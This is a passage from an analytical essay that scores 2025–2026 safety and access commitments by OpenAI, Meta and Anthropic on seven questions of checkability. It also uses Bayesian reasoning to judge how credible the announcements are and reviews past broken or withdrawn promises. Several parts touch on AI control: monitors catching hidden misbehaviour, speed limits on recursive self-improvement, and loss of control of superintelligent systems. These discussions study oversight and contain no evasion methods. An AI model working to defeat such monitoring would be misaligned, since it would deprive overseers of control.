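| What follows if the company misses or changes the promise? | "We will update this plan as we learn." | "If we miss the date, we will sell no new premium plans until we meet it. We will announce any change 60 days ahead." |

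The outsider can be an auditor who sees confidential records, as long as the auditor is allowed to publish a verdict. A precise figure that nobody outside the company will see scores 1. If two careful scorers disagree about whether an answer deserves a 2, it should get a 1, because their disagreement shows that outsiders can't tell.

Suppose a company makes a promise that sounds firm, "From January 2028 we will devote a quarter of our compute to safety." The date scores 2, and so does the trigger, because the promise takes effect on that date and doesn't depend on an event. The measure and the resources score only 1 each, because the company hasn't explained what counts as safety or whether the quarter includes chips that serve customers. The company doesn't name a decision-maker, a checker or a consequence, so those three score 0 and the total is 6 out of 14.

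Totals can also mislead. A promise with five 2s and two 0s gets 10 points, and so does one with three 2s and four 1s. If the two 0s are for checking and consequences, the company has promised something precise that nobody will verify and that it can drop without consequences. It's better to look at the individual scores. It's also better to score promises about release, access, compute and governance separately, because a company may describe its safety tests precisely without saying who will get the model.

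Some companies have replaced firm or specific wording in their plans with weaker wording. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research partly as "substantially accelerating" progress compared with 2020 to 2024, for example doubling it. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Neither company clearly justified these changes. Their practice may not have changed, but outsiders lost a way to check it.

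All 12 frameworks in that study scored zero on one criterion for outside checking, because no company committed to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

### How much an announcement should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company would keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model. The company then publishes a statement that safety comes first. This is weak evidence if 90 percent of companies that would keep the promise make such statements and 80 percent of those that would break it do too. Out of 100 companies, the statement would come from 45 of the 50 that would keep the promise and 40 of the 50 that would break it. Since 45 of the 85 companies making the statement would keep the promise, the observer's belief should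 rise only from 50 to 53 percent.

Now suppose the company takes a step that could hurt it, such as letting an evaluator publish its incident logs. If 60 percent of the 50 keepers and 15 percent of the 50 breakers would do that, then 30 keepers and 7.5 breakers take the step. The estimated probability that the company is a keeper should rise to 30 ÷ 37.5, or 80 percent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

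odds after = odds before × (share of keepers who do it ÷ share of breakers who do it)

For the statement the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. For the costly step it is 0.6 ÷ 0.15, or 4.

Silence can be more informative than a statement that is easy to make. In the first example, five keepers and ten breakers say nothing about safety, so a company's silence should lower the probability that it is a keeper from 50 to 33 percent. Further statements add little, because a company willing to publish one will usually publish the others. Ten statements would raise the probability to about 76 percent only if they were independent.

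A step is good evidence that a company will keep its promise when it is a greater burden for a company that would break the promise than for one that would keep it. A $10 million grant for safety research costs both companies the same, and a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it for the publicity. Publishing incident logs is better evidence, because it hurts a company much more if the logs contain something embarrassing.

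Some commitments hurt a company only if it breaks them, such as a contract to refund customers if a promised service doesn't arrive. A promise that scores 2 works in a similar way, because a company that plans to break it can expect outsiders to notice. Precision is therefore some evidence that the company is sincere, and it also makes the promise easier to check. Legal penalties can add to the harm of breaking a promise, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a large developer by itself.

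A pause in development usually sets a company back. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, argue that a pause under Anthropic's old policy would have been "a credible signal" that the company took the risks seriously. But a company may also pause for other reasons. In the months before a share sale, even a company that would break harder promises may accept a few weeks' delay to look careful. If 40 percent of such companies would pause, instead of 15 percent, the same pause raises the belief that a company will keep its harder promises only to 60 percent.

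Nobody knows these percentages for real companies, but the method is still useful because it makes a reader consider what a company that didn't intend to follow through would have announced. If it would have announced the same thing, the announcement should change the reader's view of the company's sincerity very little.

### What became of earlier promises

The calculation also needs a starting belief, and the best guide to it is how well companies have kept past promises. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that the companies had kept these commitments, and found that the average company had met 53 percent of the study's indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

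All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Eleven gave no evidence that they had kept their promise to protect model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand AI. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69 percent, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, many of the promises described what those companies were already doing.

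The average could be too low, because a company may secure its weights well without publishing how. It could also be too high, because many companies got full marks for watermarking sound and images only because they don't make models that produce them. The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, so the uncertainty has remained.

In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team. The team worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got that compute, citing people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz's summary of that report, leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions. The New Yorker later reported, according to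 Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

Even with a number, the pledge would score only 1 for its measure, because it can be read in two ways. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024. The team should have had 40 megawatts in 2024 if the promise was for 20 percent of the 2023 amount, or 120 if it was for 20 percent of whatever OpenAI had at the time, as Quartz describes it. With 40 megawatts, OpenAI would have kept the promise on the first reading and fallen two-thirds short on the second.

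The reported 1 to 2 percent would have been at most 12 megawatts, too little on either reading. OpenAI could still have argued that most of the compute was due later in the four years. But Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after the pledge, and folded it into broader research. After that, there was no separate team whose compute outsiders could measure. Altman later told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

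Anthropic's record is mixed. In its 2023 policy, it promised stronger protections for more capable models, and in May 2025 it activated them for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters to block such help. But in February 2026, before it had to meet the policy's harder requirements, it withdrew its commitment to pause alone if it couldn't meet them.

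Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", so it often couldn't show that a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone, since RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic now sets itself "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals and grades its own progress towards them.

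The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Many people had taken the commitment as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. With the footnote, the promise would have scored lower on the criterion of what follows if the company changes course, because Anthropic itself would have judged whether the exception applied.

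Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate the extra risk from its models. They conclude that admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a commitment the company won't follow. They also worry that rivals will use the change as an excuse. By July, the Future of Life Institute had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Anthropic can't have caused all of this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for rivals' behaviour in their 2025 frameworks.

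Anthropic did at least publish its reasons with the new policy, so outsiders could dispute them. Its policy page also lists marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which made the largest change. An open withdrawal damages trust less than a silent one, but people still lose the protection they had been counting on.

These cases suggest that companies tend to keep promises that are easy to keep or help sell the product, and to break or withdraw those that require scarce chips or would slow them down. The evidence is thin, and broken promises attract more reporting than kept ones. Still, for a promise that competes with a launch, a starting estimate of 20 percent that the company will keep it seems more reasonable than 50. The easy statement would then raise the estimate to 22 percent, and the step that requires sacrifice would raise it to 50. The starting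 estimate should be much higher for a promise to sell the product in more countries, because the company profits from keeping it.

### Bad detail, honest vagueness and secrets

A promise can be precise and still be bad. "We will release any model unless our tests predict more than 10,000 deaths" has a clear trigger but would be a terrible policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can do well in their own scoring with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. The seven questions cover whether outsiders can check a promise, so a reader also has to ask whether keeping it would do any good. The credibility criterion of Alaga and colleagues can help with this, as it calls for a plausible chain from each measure to lower risk, evidence for the links, and agreement among experts.

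Precise triggers can also distort the measurements they depend on. Under Anthropic's old policy, announcing that a model had reached a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, which gave it an incentive to conclude that the model fell short. Measurement by an outside party reduces that problem, but doesn't help if the threshold is set at the wrong level.

A vague plan may be honest when nobody knows the facts. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. An exact threshold would have implied knowledge the company didn't have. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording can suit a framework meant to help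 a company learn, but say it is a poor basis for holding the company to account.

A company that doesn't know the right threshold can still say exactly how it will choose one. It could write, "By 1 March the safety committee will publish a threshold, or explain why it can't, and until then we will not release the model." That scores 2 for the deadline without claiming to know what the threshold should be. The company can't do this for every unknown, and it is better to score 1 honestly than to make up details to score 2. But if the company admits that it doesn't know how to make a model safe, its announcement shouldn't reassure anyone that the model will be safe.

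Some details have to stay secret, because a list of the exact defences around a model's weights would help a thief, and the questions in a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. But companies differ widely in how much they publish about the same subject. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards, while xAI's 2025 framework mentions only "appropriate information security standards". Amazon evidently thought it could publish that much without helping attackers.

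A company can show an auditor the details it withholds for security reasons and let the auditor publish a verdict, provided the audit goes deep enough to find a hidden failure. Security is a much weaker reason for not saying who can stop a release, when free users will get a model, or what the company will do if it misses that date.

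## Four announced plans put to the test

The chief executives of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all published plans under their names for AI that exceeds human abilities. Here, four of these texts are scored on the seven questions. On each question, a text gets credit for its best answer, even if that answer covers only one of several promises. A proposal for governments or the whole industry counts as an answer, but calling something important does not. A company's other documents don't change the score, though they may show that the company has already answered a question its essay leaves open.

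### OpenAI's plan of June 2026

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set OpenAI three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while spreading the gains, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. The plan, also titled *Built to benefit everyone*, came out on 8 June, the day OpenAI announced its draft registration for a share sale.

Altman and Pachocki's plan scores 4 out of 14. They want an international organisation that would help the world take joint action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The plan scores 1 for who decides and 1 for the trigger, because they don't explain who would run the organisation or how anyone would recognise when a slowdown is needed.

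OpenAI's statement about the automated researcher scores 1 for its deadline and 1 for its measure. OpenAI writes that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems". The date is exact, but OpenAI calls this an "internal belief", so missing it would not break a promise. The measure is vague, because OpenAI could call the fraction significant even if AI were doing only a tenth of the research. OpenAI gives no date or definition for the personal AGI, which matters to far more people.

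The plan scores 0 on resources, checking and consequences. Altman and Pachocki mention public oversight once, in a list of things that "matter". They give no figure for chips or power and set no condition that a model must meet before release. They also don't mention access tiers, so a free user can't tell whether their personal AGI would be the same one a $500 subscriber gets.

OpenAI's other documents answer the question about release best. Its frameworks set capability tiers and require residual risk to be acceptable. The chief executive decides, and the Foundation's safety committee can overrule him. Altman's April principles add that systems should be released in steps. The documents are less helpful on access and capacity. OpenAI's help pages list what each plan includes today, but the company can change them at any time. The 30 gigawatts it plans to have by 2030 are for all uses of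 its chips, with none reserved for free users.

In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should "democratically decide" the limits on AI systems, but admitted that it didn't yet know how to design a way for them to do so. It promised to experiment and paid for some small trials that year, but the June plan still contains no design for this kind of oversight.

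In the plan's defence, a company can reasonably keep a statement of purpose separate from its operating rules, and "may" fits the uncertainty of a forecast. Altman and Pachocki also raise the possibility of a coordinated slowdown, which a company interested only in sales would have little reason to mention, although doing so requires nothing of the company until the organisation exists.

The most serious objection concerns the automated researcher. Amodei wants the law to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, while OpenAI has made automating its research a company goal. Altman and Pachocki reply that people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. That may be true, but then it matters even more that the plan doesn't specify what would make OpenAI slow its automated research. By September Pachocki, who wrote the plan with Altman, was calling for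 stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, and acknowledge that its benefits spread unevenly. The comparison is a good argument for naming resources and dates, because private utilities left most American farms without power until federal loans began to pay for rural lines in the 1930s.

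### Eight sentences that would make the plan checkable

OpenAI could add these sentences to the June plan without changing the rest. The figures are invented, and OpenAI might have good reasons to choose others.

1. A personal AGI is an assistant that completes, without help, at least 80 percent of the tasks in a public test of everyday work that outside researchers maintain.
2. Every free account will get 100,000 tokens a day on a model that passes this test, and we will not cut that allowance to serve paying customers.
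3. Every adult in a country where the law allows our service will be able to open a free account by 31 December 2030.
4. By that date free accounts will have first claim on 10 gigawatts of our computing capacity.
5. We will release a frontier model only after the Safety and Security Committee approves it in writing, and we will publish each decision the same day.
6. Once AI systems complete a quarter of our research projects without human help, we will start no larger training run until METR confirms that our staff can still monitor them.
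7. An auditor whom California's attorney general selects will inspect our usage and computing records every year and publish its findings without our approval.
8. If we miss the allowance or the date, we will move 5 percent of our research compute to free accounts each quarter until we catch up.

The fifth sentence would be the easiest to add, since California's agreement with OpenAI already confirms that the committee can halt a release. The fourth would commit a third of the computing capacity OpenAI plans for 2030, roughly what the second would require if all 8 billion people used their full allowance. The eighth would probably meet the most resistance inside the company, because it would take chips from the research that Altman and Pachocki expect to determine the pace of progress.

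OpenAI could fairly object that nobody knows whether tokens will still be a sensible unit in 2030. In that case, it could make the same promise for one country and one year, and extend the promise once it has the results.

### Perplexity and the missing limit

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published a much shorter text, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) describes the text's two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The first is that AI developers should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and can loosen those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even perfectly aligned AI could become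 impossible to control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

They suggest perplexity as the shared measure of capability. A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gave the three actual tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given each token a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

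Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which is the loss that pretraining reduces. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, considers it the best guide to progress because he thinks most other training methods only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge amount of text. He published OpenAI's own scores on text from its internal code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, say these scores cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. They calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

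Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold should be, so their proposal doesn't yet apply to any model. If three successive models had perplexities of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, a first threshold of 2.9 would require the developer to prove its safeguards before building the second model, while a threshold of 2.5 would let it build all three without proving anything. Altman and Brockman do say that passing the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that condition also needs a number, such as the share of hidden misbehaviour that monitors must catch.

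Choosing the threshold would be hard because perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason before they answer. A limit that allowed GPT-4 but nothing much better at prediction would also have allowed GPT-5.2.

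In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and used each one's release date and perplexity to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap could therefore slow progress to no less than about half its original speed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov isn't sure this applies to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, especially if a cap led the companies to put all their effort into other methods.

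*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) also objects that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each compress a 1,000-character text to 500 bits. One splits the text into 250 tokens, so it uses 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into 200 tokens, so it uses 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.7, though it predicts the text equally well. Researchers can correct for this by counting bits per character, and Ivanov's comparison used scores that don't depend on how a model splits text. It is harder to stop a company from deliberately making its score worse. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable.

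O'Shei's other objection is that perplexity can't show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. That is a good reason to use perplexity only to decide when a developer must prove its safeguards, and to use other tests as the proof. Perplexity is useful for deciding when because it captures gains from more efficient training, which a limit on compute would miss, and because a developer can measure it before training the model to act as an agent. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls perplexity a natural metric for many ways of pacing AI.

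The essay scores 3. Its statement that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence earns a 1 for who decides, and "successive capability thresholds" earn a 1 for the trigger. Its measure, perplexity, has an exact formula but earns only a 1 because outsiders can't check scores on OpenAI's private code. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman don't say who would check that companies follow the rules or what would happen to a company that broke them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that they give no timetable.

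Faisal also criticises them for leaving out governments. OpenAI has addressed the role of governments elsewhere. The June plan calls for an international organisation, and Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. The safety frameworks set requirements for OpenAI's own models, though their tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. The first limit and the penalty for crossing it are still undecided.

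Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's essay a "fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is accurate for now, and the plan to loosen the limits over time gives him a further reason for suspicion. But one company can't set a shared limit alone, and a number that came only from OpenAI would probably suit OpenAI. Publishing the scores also gave its competitors useful information. A company that wanted only to look careful could have published the essay without them, so the scores are better evidence of sincerity than the essay.

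### Meta's promise of access for everyone

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg makes the most specific commercial promise of the four. He says Meta will offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism" that guarantees everyone "the lowest price possible" and directs capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. He also promises everyone a personal agent that works around the clock.

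An auction can set a low price only when there is enough capacity. Suppose Meta auctions 100 units and every winner pays the lowest winning bid. A company bids $10 a unit for 60 units, a trader bids $8 for 30, and a student bids $2 for 20. The company and the trader get all they want, the student gets the remaining 10, and the price is $2. The next day the company wants 80 units, so the trader gets the other 20, the student gets nothing, and the price rises to $8. Both prices are the lowest that clear the market. Meta would also decide how many units to auction, give to free users and keep for its own research, and those choices could affect the student more than the bidding does.

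The essay scores 4 on access alone, with 1 point each for who decides, the trigger, the measure and the deadline. The auction gets the point for who decides. The trigger gets 1 because users start paying when they want more than the free version offers, wherever Meta sets that point. The measure, "the lowest price possible", gets 1 since nobody outside Meta would see the bids. The deadline gets 1 because Zuckerberg expects people to use superintelligence "in the next few years". He doesn't specify an amount of capacity, an auditor or a penalty for the access promise. The missing amount matters most, because giving everyone an agent that works all day would take hundreds of gigawatts at today's efficiency.

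Meta's safety framework sets out when the company would hold back a model or halt its development. Zuckerberg also signed the White House accord, which calls for an outside audit of safety controls but not of prices. How much the free version will include and how the auction will work remain open.

Zuckerberg's best argument is that a balance of power is the foundation of safety. He writes that democracy and economics have shown there is no single right answer to what makes a good life, so people should direct AI for themselves, and that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked in the past. OpenAI's November essay contains the strongest reply, though it isn't aimed at him. If nobody can control a system far more capable than people, giving one to everyone doesn't create a balance of power among people. Zuckerberg's argument addresses misuse by a government or a company much better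 than it addresses loss of control.

### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's own steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation and lists what Anthropic is already doing. The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. It builds on a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on risks can keep up.

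Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes the main provisions. Government agencies, or "third-party organizations they license", would carry out mandatory tests. Developers couldn't train or release a model past "certain capability thresholds" unless they had made "corresponding improvements" to its safety and security. These phrases score 1 each for who decides, the trigger and the measure. They describe a regulator's powers fairly well, but not precisely enough to predict whether it would block a particular model.

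Anthropic's own steps get the higher scores. The company won't start pretraining its next model before January. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will also wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones, as Lotz reports. Together these commitments get a 2, because METR's staff inside Anthropic could tell whether the company kept them. The embedded evaluators get a 2 for checking, because METR can say publicly whether it still has the access Anthropic promised. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access is meant to be permanent. A 2 means only that the promise can be checked, and Anthropic can still require redactions.

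The six-week delay earns a 1 for resources, because it provides time for security and alignment work but doesn't show how much gets done. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This earns a 1 for consequences, because outsiders can't tell when a belief has changed. The total is 9.

The 14-day wait is a small restriction. Suppose each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last, and Anthropic trains a new one every 90 days (both figures are invented). Using the old model for the first 14 days would then reduce the company's research over those 90 days by about 3 percent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. A 60-day wait would reduce research by about 11 percent.

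Other Anthropic documents fill in part of the outline. In June Amodei named four risks that mandatory tests should cover, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026): cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Responsible Scaling Policy describes thresholds for most of these and names the two officers who decide. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Amodei is calling for mandatory tests of a danger that Anthropic covers only in other documents. It remains unclear which models count as advancing the frontier and how good the misuse filters must be before Anthropic resumes general releases.

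Anthropic also hasn't proposed a shared measure. Mowshowitz complains in Don't Worry About the Vase that the company prefers capability tests to perplexity but hasn't named a specific alternative. If the two companies agreed, OpenAI could supply the measure that Anthropic hasn't settled on, and Anthropic could supply the thresholds that OpenAI's measure lacks.

The best defence of Amodei's plan is that Anthropic has begun to act on it, at some disadvantage to itself, while asking for rules that would bind it along with everyone else. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and doesn't want companies that comply with a federal law to be protected from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted an easy law would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on both.

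Amodei's premise is that people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Tests, evaluators and a slower pace give developers time for careful engineering, if that is enough. But if nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers, these measures would only delay the danger. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standards are too low, but he accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models.

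### The scores side by side

The Meta column covers only the promise of access. Anthropic's column includes both the proposed law and the company's own steps.

| Question | OpenAI, June | OpenAI, November | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | 1: "an international organization" | 1: society | 1: an auction, for paid capacity | 1: agencies or organisations "they license" |
| On what trigger? | 1: "when needed" | 1: "successive capability thresholds" | 1: users "who want to pay" | 1: "certain capability thresholds" |
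| By what measure? | 1: "a significant fraction" | 1: perplexity, on private code | 1: "the lowest price possible" | 1: "corresponding improvements" |
| With what resources? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1: six weeks for security and alignment |
| By when? | 1: "by March of 2028 we may" | 0 | 1: "in the next few years" | 2: 14 days, and not before January |
| Checked by whom? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2: evaluators with "employee-like access" |
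| What follows if missed or changed? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1: "we would stop" |
| **Total out of 14** | **4** | **3** | **4** | **9** |
| Still open after other documents | Who gets which version, when, and with how much capacity | The first limit, who checks it, and the penalty | The size of the free version and the auction's rules | Which models the wait covers, and when releases resume |
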